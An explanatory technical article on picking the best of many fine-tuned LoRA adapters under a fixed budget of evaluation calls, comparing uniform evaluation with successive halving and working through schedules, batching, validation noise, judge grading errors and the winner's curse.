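# Successive halving and uniform evaluation for choosing among fine-tuned models

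## What is being chosen, and what does the budget buy?

Successive halving and uniform evaluation are two ways to pick the best of many fine-tuned models when money or time limits the number of test runs. Uniform evaluation tests every model on the same number of examples and picks the one with the highest average score. Successive halving tests every model on a few examples, drops the weaker ones, and uses the remaining test runs on the models that are left. Both methods are older than large language models, and most of the theory about them comes from an idealised problem about slot machines.

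### Why there are so many models to choose from

Developers build a large language model in two phases. Pre-training gives it general abilities from a very large body of text. Fine-tuning trains it further, on far fewer examples, for a particular task or style of answering. Updating every weight (a number that training adjusts) takes a lot of memory and produces another full-sized model to store.

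Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids both costs. It leaves the original weights frozen. Beside a weight matrix W with m rows and d columns it trains two thin matrices, U (m by r) and V (r by d), where the rank r is small. For an input x the layer then computes

h = Wx + UVx

instead of Wx alone. If m and d are both 4,096 and r is 16, W holds about 16.8 million numbers and the two thin matrices together hold 131,072, or 0.8% as many. *ALTO* (2026), a paper on running many LoRA training jobs at once, likewise puts the addition at under 1% of the base model's parameters. The trained matrices for all the affected layers make up an adapter, which works only on top of the base model that it modifies.

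A variant of this kind needs megabytes of storage rather than the gigabytes of a full copy, and it takes little skill to make. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models*, a 2026 review of the method, includes sample code that turns on LoRA with two extra commands. As a result, there are many variants. Kliukovkin (2026), in *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?*, listed the adapters of seven widely used base models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, and found 8,530 repositories on 24 November 2026. The median adapter file for a base model with 8 billion parameters was 160 MiB. Sixty-four files of that size fit in 10 GiB, while the same number of full copies, at two bytes per weight, would need about a terabyte.

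These counts overstate the real choice somewhat. Ten accounts supplied 32% of the adapters that Kliukovkin analysed, and the listing includes duplicates and multiple snapshots from the same training run. *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (2026) started with all the public adapters for a popular model, Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct, and removed those with no licence information, unsuitable formats or broken weights. That left 958, still far more than anyone would want to test thoroughly. A single team can also produce dozens of adapters by varying the rank, the data or the training procedure.

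The candidates are finished models or adapters, and their descriptions are little help in choosing among them. Kahana, Horwitz and Hoshen (2026), in *Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories*, looked for obscure fine-tuned models that beat the popular ones in the same family. Over 90% of those they found had no documentation of the relevant strength. Someone who wants the best candidate therefore has to run them.

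### The table, the budget and uniform evaluation

Comparing the candidates requires labelled examples of the task, called items, such as questions with known answers. The items used to choose the winner form the validation set. Other items, held back until the choice is made, form the test set and are used to measure the winner. The two sets need to be separate because the winner's score on the validation items tends to overstate its performance. Dhasade, Kermarrec and colleagues (2026), in *Effective LoRA Adapter Routing using Task Representations*, used at most 200 validation items per task and a test set of 50 more.

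An evaluation call runs one candidate on one item and scores the answer, usually 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Each call fills one cell in a table with a row for each candidate and a column for each item. *Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization* (Tolochinsky, Tenzer and Romano, 2026) uses this setup and gives examples of what evaluation can cost. A single evaluation on GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, can cost $2,829, and one recent comparison of nine models on nine benchmarks cost roughly $40,000. Adapters answering short questions are much cheaper to evaluate, but there may be thousands of them.

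The budget is the total number of calls, fixed in advance. Counting calls makes sense as long as every candidate uses about the same compute per call. This is roughly true of adapters on one base model, and Kahana and colleagues compared models only with others descended from the same ancestor to keep it true.

Uniform evaluation divides the budget equally. With a budget of B calls and K candidates, each candidate gets n = B/K items (rounded down if need be). Its score is the plain average over those items,

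average for candidate i = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n,

where the s are its scores on the n items. The candidate with the highest average wins, and a coin toss can settle a tie.

With 64 adapters, a validation set of 200 items and a budget of 6,400 calls, uniform evaluation tests each adapter on 100 items. Testing every adapter on every item would take 64 × 200 = 12,800 calls, so half the adapter-item pairs go untested. Successive halving would leave just as many pairs untested, but most of them would involve adapters that did badly at the start.

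Whether a full table of 12,800 calls would identify the best model with certainty depends on what "best" means. Tolochinsky and colleagues define the best model as the one with the highest average over a fixed set of examples, and a full table would identify that model exactly. But someone who plans to deploy the winner wants the highest average over all the inputs the task will bring. That average is the candidate's true score, and even a full table only estimates it, because the 200 items are a sample of those inputs.

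### Two measures of success

A candidate's gap is how far its true score falls below the best candidate's. Two common measures of a selection procedure depend on these gaps. One is the probability that the procedure picks the best candidate. The other is the expected shortfall, where the shortfall is the gap of the candidate it picks. Bandit papers call the shortfall "simple regret".

The two can disagree about which procedure is better. Suppose there are three adapters, and two procedures that pick them with the following frequencies:

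| Adapter | True score | Procedure X picks it | Procedure Y picks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 70% of the time | 50% of the time |
| Second | 79% | never | 50% of the time |
| Third | 60% | 30% of the time | never |

Procedure X picks the best adapter 70% of the time, compared with 50% for procedure Y. But when X misses, its pick is 20 percentage points worse than the best adapter, while Y's is 1 point worse. The expected shortfall is therefore 0.3 × 20 = 6 points for X and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 points for Y, so Y is the better choice for anyone who will use the chosen adapter.

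Audibert, Bubeck and Munos (2010), in *Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits*, give the inequality that ties the two measures together. Write e for the chance of a wrong choice and let scores run from 0 to 1. Then

smallest gap × e ≤ expected shortfall ≤ e.

The left side holds because every wrong choice falls short of the best by at least the smallest gap, and the right side holds because no choice can fall short by more than 1. Audibert and colleagues conclude that studying e alone does little harm. That is reasonable for their purpose, because they study how fast the error shrinks as the budget grows, and a constant factor hardly affects that rate. Their conclusion is less reassuring at a budget of 6,400 calls. If the two best adapters differ by a tenth of a point, the right side of the inequality is a thousand times the left.

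Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, objected that a right-or-wrong criterion does not measure how close the chosen option is to the best. This objection applies especially to public adapters. A collection that holds duplicates and neighbouring snapshots of one training run is likely to have near-ties at the top, so it is easy to miss the best adapter but still choose one that performs almost as well.

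Researchers have not settled on one measure. *Rate-optimal Design for Anytime Best Arm Identification* (2025) treats the probability of error as the natural measure, and Tolochinsky and colleagues also aim to identify the best model. Kahana and colleagues aim to minimise the shortfall instead. Results for one measure do not translate directly into results for the other.

### Best-arm identification and its history

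The problem can be framed as a multi-armed bandit, in which a player faces a row of slot machines, or arms, with unknown average payouts and learns about an arm only by pulling it. In the classic form, the player tries to maximize total winnings, so pulling poor arms lowers the result. Best-arm identification judges the player only on the arm recommended at the end.

Bubeck and colleagues explain the difference with medical trials. In a trial for a severe disease, patients who get the worse treatment suffer for it. A company tests a skin cream before selling it, so what matters is the quality of the cream it sells. Choosing among adapters is like testing the cream, because a bad answer to a validation item harms nobody and uses one call.

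The candidates are the arms, and evaluation calls are the pulls. Because the number of calls is set beforehand, this is fixed-budget best-arm identification, where the goal is to make the best recommendation possible with B pulls. In the fixed-confidence form, the user instead sets a tolerable risk of error, say 5%, and the procedure pulls until it can meet that figure, using as few pulls as it can. The user therefore doesn't know in advance how many calls it will take. Balagopalan, Li and colleagues (2026) proved that the fixed-budget form is no harder than the fixed-confidence form, up to logarithmic factors, by constructing a method that turns any fixed-confidence algorithm into a fixed-budget one.

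The idea of dropping weak models partway through testing goes back at least to Maron and Moore's *Hoeffding Races* (1994). They noted that brute force takes one evaluation per model per test point (their "test set" is now called a validation set). In a race, each step draws one point at random and tests every surviving model on it. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average can stray from its true value, gives an interval for each model's error rate. The race drops a model once the lowest error rate in its interval is higher than the highest in the leader's.

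On a robot-control problem with 95 models and 972 points, dropping models early took 15,637 queries, compared with 92,340 for brute force, and left six models. On a problem about pool shots, also with 95 models, it took 22,095 queries instead of 24,605 and left 75 models. Early dropping saves many queries when a few models are clearly better, but few when most of them are about equally good.

A race uses a set confidence level and may end with many models remaining. Audibert and colleagues instead fixed the budget and required a single answer. Their procedure, successive rejects, runs in K − 1 phases and drops the arm with the lowest average at the end of each, so 64 adapters take 63 phases. *Almost Optimal Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Karnin, Koren and Somekh, 2013) presented one algorithm for a target confidence and another for a fixed budget. The second, sequential halving, drops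 half the arms each round and so reduces 64 adapters to one in six rounds.

The procedure found much of its later use, and its more familiar name, in hyperparameter search, the choice of settings such as the learning rate before or during training. Jamieson and Talwalkar (2015), in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*, adopted the algorithm of Karnin and colleagues and called it successive halving. For them it had a practical advantage over successive rejects because it requires fewer checks of half-trained models on held-out data, and each check can take more computation than another training step. By their count, halving needs about two checks per arm whatever the budget. For 64 arms that is 129 checks, against 2,080 for successive rejects. *Hyperband* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2018) then made successive halving the inner loop of a widely known tuning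 method.

### More training or more items

Successive halving now refers to two ways of using a budget. In hyperparameter search, a pull is a fixed amount of training. Each round trains the surviving configurations further and compares their validation losses (a measure of error, where lower is better). When the candidates are finished adapters, there is no training between rounds, so the surviving models stay the same and the extra calls only test them on more items.

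Li and colleagues make this distinction themselves. They place Maron and Moore in a setting where training takes little compute but testing on a large validation set takes a lot, so testing on a growing subset is worthwhile. In their own setting, training runs are long and evaluation on the full validation set takes fairly little compute.

The uncertainty also differs in kind, because it comes from sampling error. A finished adapter's average over ten randomly drawn items may be far from its true score, but it is unbiased, meaning that the average of many such ten-item scores would approach the true score. Probability theory bounds the sampling error, and the bound tightens at a known rate as items are added.

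A training curve has no such bound. Jamieson and Talwalkar assume only that each configuration's loss eventually converges, at an unknown rate, so one can never rule out from a partial curve that a configuration now far behind will finish first. Its early loss can be a biased estimate of its final loss, and measuring it on more validation items would not remove the bias.

In *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning*, Schram, Hiller and colleagues (2026) use successive halving to divide training compute among language models of different sizes. Small models reach a low loss sooner and then level off, while large ones start slowly and end lower. Schram and colleagues therefore expected plain halving to favour small models in the early rounds, and they added a second model that predicts how each loss curve will continue. Finished adapters have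 no curve to predict, so if an early round removes the best of the 64, the reason is an unlucky draw of items, and a larger draw would have made the mistake less likely.

The two uses are mathematically related. Jamieson and Talwalkar point out that an arm's running average over random draws is a sequence that converges to a limit, so testing on more items is a special case of their problem. Readers therefore cannot reliably tell from a paper's citations which use it describes. For example, Dhasade and colleagues cite Jamieson and Talwalkar as their source for successive halving, but they use each round's budget to test finished adapters on validation items.

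## How does successive halving spend the budget?

Successive halving divides the budget equally among its rounds. Fewer candidates remain in each new round, so the same number of calls covers more items per candidate.

### The standard algorithm

Getting from K candidates to one by repeated halving takes log₂ K rounds, rounded up if K is not a power of two. In the algorithm of Karnin and colleagues, every round has the same three steps:

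1. Test each remaining candidate on floor(B / (S × log₂ K)) new items, where S is the number of candidates still in the running and "floor" means rounding down.
2. Rank the candidates by average score.
3. Drop the lower half. If S is odd, the middle candidate stays.

Jamieson and Talwalkar give a short proof that successive halving never exceeds its budget of B calls. A round with S survivors uses at most S × B / (S × log₂ K) = B / log₂ K calls, and there are log₂ K rounds, so the total is at most B.

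With 64 adapters and 6,400 calls there are six rounds of about 1,067 calls each:

| Round | Adapters | New items each | Items so far | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 16 | 16 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 32 | 33 | 49 | 1,056 |
| 3 | 16 | 66 | 115 | 1,056 |
| 4 | 8 | 133 | 248 | 1,064 |
| 5 | 4 | 266 | 514 | 1,064 |
| 6 | 2 | 533 | 1,047 | 1,066 |

The rounds use 6,330 calls in total, leaving 70 unused because of rounding down. Koyamada, Nishimori and Ishii (2024), in *A Batch Sequential Halving Algorithm without Performance Degradation*, assign such leftovers to the last two candidates. On this schedule, each of the two finalists answers more than ten times as many items as it would under uniform evaluation. The 32 adapters eliminated in the first round use 512 calls in total, or 8% of the budget.

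The formula fails when the budget is below K × log₂ K, because step 1 then rounds down to zero items. The minimum is 384 calls for 64 adapters and 9,580 for the 958 usable Llama adapters, so 6,400 calls would not cover even one item for each of the 958 in the first round. *Revisiting Simple Regret* (Zhao, Stephens and colleagues, 2023) handles this case by running successive halving on random subsets of increasing size and comparing the winners. A small subset may well miss the best candidate but can still contain a good one. A random 96 of the 958 adapters have about a 65% chance of including at least one of the top ten.

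### When the items run out

The table above assumes an unlimited supply of items, but the validation set has 200. After three rounds, the eight remaining adapters have each answered 115 of them. Running these adapters on the other 85 items takes 680 calls and uses up the set. Repeating items would produce the same answers unless the adapters' outputs involve some randomness. The procedure therefore stops in its fourth round, having used 3,816 calls and left 2,584 unused.

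Baharav and Tse (2019) faced the same limit in *Ultra Fast Medoid Identification via Correlated Sequential Halving*, when searching for a dataset's medoid, the point with the smallest total distance to all the others. They estimated each point's total from a sample of the others, and their version of halving caps that sample at the size of the dataset. When a round reaches the cap, the algorithm picks the best remaining point and stops. For the adapters, this amounts to a uniform evaluation of eight finalists on the whole validation set.

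The 2,584 unused calls cannot improve the comparison among the finalists, but they can improve the cuts that produced them. Suppose all of these calls go to the first round. Each extra item there takes 64 calls, but the eight finalists would have answered it later anyway, so it adds only 56 calls to the total. The unused calls are therefore enough for 46 more items, which lengthens the first round from 16 items to 62. The later cuts then come after 95 and 161 items, and the eight finalists have 39 items left to answer. This schedule uses 6,392 calls.

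Software defaults may not make this adjustment. *Tuning the hyper-parameters of an estimator*, part of the user guide for the widely used machine-learning library scikit-learn, describes a related problem. One example compares six settings with 1,000 data samples available. If the first round uses 20 samples, the last uses only 80. The library's "exhaust" option starts with 250 samples so that the last round uses all 1,000. With 200 items and two adapters in the last of six rounds, the same method would start the 64 adapters on six items each and use 1,344 calls in all. This saves computation, but someone who already has 6,400 calls available should use them on a longer first round.

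### Changing the schedule

Equal shares and halving are conventions, and other schedules can fit the same budget. Shahrampour, Noshad and Tarokh (2016), in *On Sequential Elimination Algorithms for Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits*, state the constraint that all of them must meet. If d₁ candidates leave at the first cut after n₁ items each, d₂ leave at the second after n₂ items in total, and so on through R rounds, then

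d₁n₁ + d₂n₂ + … + (d_R + 1)n_R ≤ B.

The extra 1 in the last term is the winner. For the schedule with the long first round, the sum is 32 × 62 + 16 × 95 + 8 × 161 + 8 × 200 = 6,392. The validation set adds the condition that no n can exceed 200. Here are some schedules that meet both conditions:

| Schedule | Items before each cut | Finalists tested on all 200 items | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard halving, stopped at 200 items | 16, 49, 115 | 8 | 3,816 |
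| Halving with a long first round | 62, 95, 161 | 8 | 6,392 |
| Keeping a quarter each time, stopped at 200 items | 33, 166 | 4 | 4,376 |
| One cut to 16 | 66 | 16 | 6,368 |
| One cut to 8 | 85 | 8 | 6,360 |
| One cut to 4 | 93 | 4 | 6,380 |
| Uniform evaluation | no cut | none (all 64 stop at 100) | 6,400 |

Keeping fewer candidates at each cut means fewer rounds, so each round gets a larger share of the budget. If a quarter survive, there are three rounds, and the first gives each adapter 33 items instead of 16. But the first cut then eliminates 48 adapters based on only 33 items each, while standard halving gets down to 16 adapters only after those still in the running have answered 49. Li and colleagues recommend keeping a third or a quarter in hyperparameter search. Their theory suggests keeping 1/e, or about 37%, but they say results are not very sensitive to the choice. A third is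 also the default in scikit-learn's *HalvingGridSearchCV*.

Successive halving makes the same number of calls in each round, so each time it halves the number of candidates, the number of new items per survivor doubles. Shahrampour and colleagues study a more flexible rule that drops one candidate at a time. The number of items each candidate has answered before each cut is proportional to 1/m^p, where m is the number of candidates remaining. As p approaches zero, every candidate gets the same number of items, as in uniform evaluation. A large p leaves most of the budget for the last few candidates. With only 200 items, steep growth soon stops being useful. Uniform evaluation already gives each adapter 100 items, so no schedule can more than double the number used in the final comparison.

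The first cut removes the most candidates on the least evidence, and the standard algorithm never brings a dropped candidate back. Brandt, Wever and colleagues warn in *Best Arm Identification with Retroactively Increased Sampling Budget for More Resource-Efficient HPO* that too small a starting budget in hyperparameter search rejects promising configurations too early. A longer first round also protects finished adapters against an unlucky draw of items, but each item added there uses more of the budget than one added later, because every candidate must be evaluated on it.

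Testing 32 finalists on all 200 items would use the whole budget, so a single cut has to remove more than half of the adapters. Reducing the number of finalists from 16 to 4 lets each adapter answer 27 more items before the cut. With a single cut to eight, every eliminated adapter has answered 85 items. Under halving with a long first round, the half dropped first have answered only 62 items each, but the eight dropped last have answered 161. A single cut therefore better protects a strong adapter that starts very badly, while gradual halving better protects one that starts in the middle of the field.

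*Box Thirding* (Hwang and Park, 2026) delays some of these decisions by comparing candidates three at a time. The best of the three gets more samples and moves up a level, the worst is dropped, and the middle one stays at the same level to be compared again, using its earlier score and no new samples. If a third of the candidates move up at the first comparison, a ninth at the second and so on, half of them eventually move up, the same fraction as in halving. The extra comparisons give the middle candidates another chance without using more calls.

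### Pooled scores, fresh scores and ties

By the second cut of the standard schedule, each surviving model has answered 16 items in the first round and 33 in the second. The cut can be based on each model's average over all 49 items or over only the latest 33. Shahrampour and colleagues describe halving as leaving out earlier rounds, and *On conditional versus marginal bias in multi-armed bandits* (2020) defines it with the current round's average alone, whereas *Halve-Then-Greedy* (2026) uses cumulative scores.

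Using only each round's new scores simplifies the proofs. An adapter may survive the first cut partly through luck on its 16 items, and pooling scores across rounds carries that luck into the next average. Averaging only the new scores avoids this, so a standard bound on sampling error applies to each round separately. Baharav and Tse discard earlier samples in their theory for this reason but keep them in practice.

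Theoretical analysis can also cover pooling. For successive rejects, Audibert and colleagues assume that all the rewards exist before the procedure begins. In the adapter example, this means the table of answers is already filled in. Every adapter then has an average over its first 49 items, even if the procedure never computes it, and the bound applies to those averages.

Pooling is the better choice for someone with 200 items. Under the standard schedule, fresh scoring discards 16 of each survivor's 49 answers at the second cut and 49 of 115 at the third. It wastes far more with the long first round. The second cut would use only 33 items after the first had used 62, and the final choice among eight adapters would use 39 items instead of 200.

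A simple way to pool is to shuffle the validation set once and have every adapter answer the items in that order. In the standard schedule, the first round covers items 1 to 16, the second 17 to 49 and the third 50 to 115, and the finalists continue to item 200. At each cut, all the remaining adapters have answered the same items, and each adapter's score is its plain average over all the items so far. Without the shuffle, the first 16 items might all be of one kind, because files often group items by topic or difficulty.

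Averages over different numbers of items are harder to compare. An adapter dropped after getting 13 of 16 items right averages 81%, and a finalist with 160 of 200 right averages 80%, but the finalist's average is much more reliable. The standard algorithm avoids this problem by never reconsidering dropped candidates. In *Halve-Then-Greedy*, dropped candidates get no more samples but can still win at the end, when candidates are compared using a score that accounts for the uncertainty in each average.

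Ties are common in the first round because the 64 adapters can get only 17 different scores on 16 items. If every adapter had a true score of 70%, on average about 29 would get at least 12 items right and about 13 would get exactly 11. The next round has 32 places, so those 13 would be tied for the last three.

Audibert and colleagues break ties at random. Jamieson and Talwalkar's version keeps every candidate tied with the last qualifier. Under this rule, 42 adapters would advance in this example, and the formula would give each of them 25 new items in the second round instead of 33. Either rule is better than letting a sorting routine break the ties, since many routines keep tied entries in their original order and so favour adapters listed first.

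### Successive rejects and Hyperband

Successive rejects spreads out the cuts by dropping one candidate at a time. Before the cut that reduces m candidates to m − 1, each of them has answered

n = (B − K) / (L × m) items, rounded up, where L = 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K.

For 64 adapters, L is about 4.24. The procedure drops the first adapter after 24 items, the thirty-second after 46, and the fifty-seventh after 187. The remaining seven finish all 200 items, for a total of 4,639 calls. Compared with standard halving, the procedure tests the first adapters it drops on more items and leaves less of the budget unused.

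Jamieson and Talwalkar preferred halving because it needs fewer checks of half-trained models. That reason does not apply to finished adapters, whose averages can be computed from stored answers without running the models again. Cutting one adapter at a time still has a practical drawback. It takes 57 cuts to get from 64 adapters to seven, while standard halving gets to eight in three, and the hardware may sit idle before each cut while the last answers come in. Some phases also add no new items. The formula gives 24 items for both m = 64 and m = 63, so the first two adapters are cut based on the same answers.

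A fixed budget for hyperparameter search can give many configurations a little training or a few configurations a lot. Hyperband, by Li and colleagues, tries a range of compromises by running several schedules, called brackets. In their example, which limits each configuration to 81 units of training, the most aggressive of five brackets starts 81 configurations on one unit each and keeps a third at every cut. The least aggressive trains five configurations for the full 81 units and makes no cuts. Hyperband selects the best result from any bracket and uses roughly five times as much training as a single bracket.

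Splitting 6,400 calls among five brackets would leave 1,280 for each, or 20 per adapter if every bracket included all 64. Reusing stored answers across brackets would offset part of this reduction. There is also less reason to hedge by running several brackets here, because the sampling error of a score on 62 items is easy to calculate, unlike the future course of a training curve. The gaps between the adapters are still unknown, so choosing the length of the first round still involves some guesswork.

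The standard algorithm requires all the candidates at the start, which is a further problem for a team that keeps training new adapters. Brandt and colleagues propose a version that extends a finished run. Candidates promoted in the first run keep their places, and new candidates compete for the additional places with those that missed promotion earlier. This avoids a rerun, but it also keeps earlier promotions that were mistakes. In the worst case, none of those promotions would have happened if all the candidates had been there from the start.

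### Running the calls in batches

Graphics processors are most efficient when they handle many calls at once. Calls within a round do not depend on one another, so they can run in batches. At the end of a round, however, the remaining calls may fill only part of a batch, and filling the rest means starting the next round before all the scores are in.

Koyamada and colleagues solve this by changing the order of the calls. Their method, advance-first sequential halving, finishes all of one candidate's items for the round before it starts on the next candidate. When a batch runs past the end of a round, the spare calls go to the leaders among the candidates that have already finished. With K candidates and batches of b calls, they prove that the method makes exactly the same choice as the unbatched algorithm if the number of batches is at least

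max(4, K / b) × log₂ K,

with the logarithm rounded up. For 32 candidates, 20 batches of 5,000 calls therefore give the same answer as 100,000 calls made one by one.

The 64 adapters need at least 24 batches, so 25 batches of 256 calls satisfy the condition and use 6,400 calls. On the standard schedule with unlimited items, the first four batches complete the first round. The ninth batch contains the last 32 calls of the second round, all for one adapter, and has room for 224 more. Those 224 calls go to the four highest-scoring adapters among the 31 that have finished. The third round has 16 places, so all four would qualify whatever the last adapter scored. The proof shows that, under the stated condition, the next round always has enough places to fill a batch this way.

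With so few rounds, it is often simpler to leave the last batch of each round partly empty. In the second round, this would waste 224 of the 1,280 slots in five batches. The reordering is more useful when batches are large compared with a round.

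## How does validation noise distort the choice and the winner's score?

Uniform evaluation and successive halving both rank adapters by their average scores on validation items. These averages differ from the true scores because the validation set contains only some of the task's possible items, an adapter may answer the same item differently on a second run, and the grader may mark an answer incorrectly. These errors can lead to the wrong choice. They also make the winner's validation score too high on average, even when the choice is good.

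### Items, answers and graders

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, uses the term data noise for the error that comes from drawing one set of questions rather than another. Prediction noise comes from the model's giving different answers to the same question. Measured as variances (average squared distances from the mean), the two add up:

total variance = data variance + prediction variance.

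When every answer scores 0 or 1, the total variance for one answer to one random item is p(1 − p), where p is the adapter's true score. This holds whether or not the adapter's answers vary from run to run. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, Wang compared two settings of temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output. Data noise was larger at 0.2 and prediction noise was larger at 0.8, but the total was about the same. Deterministic answers therefore make a score repeatable without bringing it closer to the true score.

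Across more than 100,000 pairs of models, Wang found that prediction noise usually contributed more than data noise to the difference between two models' scores. Averaging several answers per item reduces the prediction noise but not the data noise. Answering a new item reduces both, so it is the better use of a call while new items remain.

Grading errors behave differently, because they can shift a score in one direction. They are rare when a program compares a short answer with a key, and more common when another language model acts as the judge. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a judge by its sensitivity, the share of right answers that it accepts, and its specificity, the share of wrong answers that it rejects. The score to expect is then

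sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p).

The paper's example is a judge that rejects 10% of right answers and accepts 30% of wrong ones. This judge overstates any accuracy below 75% and understates any accuracy above that. An adapter with a true score of 70% would get 72% on average, and one with 60% would get 66%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 6, so it takes about 2.6 times as many items to tell the two adapters apart as reliably as with perfect grading.

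More validation items do not help if the judge's error rates differ between adapters. Suppose a third adapter has a true score of 68% but writes more persuasively, so the judge accepts 45% of its wrong answers. Its expected score is about 76%, and it would beat the 70% adapter on any large validation set. The usual remedy is to have people grade a sample of the answers and use their grades to estimate the judge's error rates. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) finds that such human labels are necessary both for scoring one model and for comparing two. The calculations below assume a grader that makes no mistakes.

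### How far an average strays

The standard error measures how far an average typically lies from the true score. For an average over m randomly drawn items it is

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / m).

A model's average validation score falls within one standard error of its true score about two thirds of the time, and within two standard errors about 95% of the time. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of validation items, so halving it takes four times as many items.

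The formula gives the standard error for estimating the true score on the whole task. The error is smaller for estimating only the average over the 200 validation items, because each answer fixes part of that average. If m of the 200 items are drawn at random, the standard error is multiplied by √((200 − m) / 199). The table gives both versions for an adapter with 70% accuracy that always gives the same answer to the same item.

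| Items answered | Standard error for the whole task | Standard error for the 200-item average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14.5 points | 14.2 points |
| 16 | 11.5 points | 11.0 points |
| 50 | 6.5 points | 5.6 points |
| 100 | 4.6 points | 3.2 points |
| 200 | 3.2 points | 0 |

The right-hand column applies to the fixed benchmarks of Tolochinsky and colleagues, and the middle column applies to a team that will deploy the adapter. That team still has an error of 3.2 points after scoring all 200 items, and no schedule can remove it because every schedule draws on the same items.

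If the adapters' answers do vary from run to run, running them again on the same items can still reduce part of that error. Wang found that a simple model of question difficulty fits many benchmarks well. Under this model, half of the variance in a single model's answers is prediction noise. A second run of each finalist on all 200 items would then lower its standard error from 3.2 points to 2.8. Eight finalists would need 1,600 calls, fewer than the 2,584 that standard halving leaves unused.

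### Two adapters in the wrong order

Take two adapters with different true scores and test each on m items. The difference between their averages is centred on the gap, and if their errors are independent, the variances add:

standard error of the difference = √((p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / m).

The worse adapter comes out ahead when noise outweighs the gap. For moderately large m, the chance of this is close to Φ(−gap / standard error of the difference), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Here the better adapter has a true score of 70%, and a coin toss settles ties:

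| Items each | Gap of 2 points | Gap of 5 points | Gap of 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 45% | 38% | 28% |
| 50 | 41% | 30% | 15% |
| 100 | 38% | 22% | 7% |
| 200 | 33% | 14% | 2% |

When the gap is 2 points, the worse adapter wins a third of the time, even with all 200 items. Reducing the chance of a wrong order to 5% would take about 120 items for a gap of 10 points, 470 for a gap of 5 and 2,900 for a gap of 2. Wang makes a similar calculation for HumanEval, a programming benchmark with 164 questions. Two models scoring near 50% must differ by 11 points before an ordinary test at the 5% level can separate them, if the test ignores that both models answered the same questions.

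Adapters tested on the same items tend to get the same ones wrong, so part of the noise cancels when their scores are compared, and the chance of ranking them in the wrong order is usually lower than in the table.

### Why more candidates make it worse

Suppose the best of 64 adapters has a true score of 70% and the other 63 have 65%. On 100 items, the best adapter outscores any given rival 78% of the time. But it has to outscore all 63, and some of them will score high by luck. If errors are independent, it finishes first only about 11% of the time. The chosen adapter's true score is then on average 4.4 points below the best, only slightly better than the 4.9 points for a random pick. If the rivals all have 60% instead, the best adapter finishes first about 39% of the time.

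The first cut of successive halving is easier to pass because the best adapter only needs to finish in the top half. Against 63 rivals at 65%, it does so about 67% of the time on 16 items and 80% on 62 items. Both rates are much higher than 11%, but the adapter must still pass the later cuts and win the final comparison.

The same luck raises the winner's score. Suppose that all 64 adapters have a true score of 70% and that each answers its own random set of 100 items. Their measured scores vary around 70% with a standard error of 4.6 points. The highest of 64 independent normal draws lies about 2.3 standard errors above the mean, so the winner scores about 81%. Its true score is still 70%, so on new items its score would fall by about 11 points. This is called the winner's curse, a term from auctions, where the highest bidder is likely to be the one who overestimated the prize the most.

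The number of candidates affects the inflation of the winner's score less than the number of items does. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give the expected maximum as 1.03 standard errors for 4 candidates and 1.77 for 16. For the 958 usable Llama adapters it would be about 3.2. If each candidate still gets 100 items, going from 64 to 958 candidates raises the inflation by less than half. On a fixed budget, however, adding candidates leaves fewer items for each.

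Real adapters differ in quality, and part of the winner's lead is then genuine. Hu and Tang model this by assuming that the true scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s and that independent errors have standard deviation e. On average, the real share of the winner's lead over the field is

s² / (s² + e²).

The rest is luck. Applied to 64 adapters with 100 items each, so that e is 4.6 points, the model gives these averages:

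| Spread of true scores (s) | Winner's measured lead over the average adapter | Real lead | Overstatement | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 10.7 | 0 | 10.7 | 0 |
| 2 points | 11.7 | 1.9 | 9.8 | 2.8 |
| 5 points | 15.9 | 8.6 | 7.3 | 3.1 |
| 10 points | 25.8 | 21.3 | 4.5 | 2.1 |

The winner's score is overstated most when the adapters are equally good and the choice does not matter, so an inflated score is not evidence of a bad choice. The shortfall from the best adapter peaks at about 3.2 points, when the true spread is slightly smaller than the standard error. A wrong choice loses little when the spread is narrower, and the best adapters are easier to identify when it is wider.

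### What recent measurements found

In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated the winner's curse on 14 language-model benchmarks. They repeatedly drew a smaller sample of a benchmark's tasks, ranked the models again, and recorded how far the winner's score on the sample exceeded its average on the full benchmark. To estimate the inflation in the winner's score, they averaged these excesses and rescaled the result to the full number of tasks. The estimates ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, with the largest on a benchmark of only 50 tasks.

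On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, two of 173 entries tied for the lead at 79.2%. Their score was inflated by an estimated 0.9 points, which is larger than 7 of the 13 increases in the top score during 2025. If all 173 entries were equally good and had independent errors, the inflation would be nearly 5 points. The actual figure is probably lower because few entries were close to the top and all entries attempted the same tasks.

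As a check, Xu and colleagues chose each winner on half of a benchmark's tasks and scored it again on the other half. The two scores differed by 2.38 points on average across the benchmarks, and subtracting the estimated inflation reduced the difference to 0.73 points.

Inflation is much larger on very small validation sets. Hu and Tang studied loops in which a language model rewrites its own instructions and keeps a rewrite if it scores better. The final score on the selection items was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 held-out items when the loop used 16 selection items, and 1 to 5 points higher when it used 256. These loops reuse the same items for up to 20 generations, so a single choice among finished adapters would probably inflate the score less.

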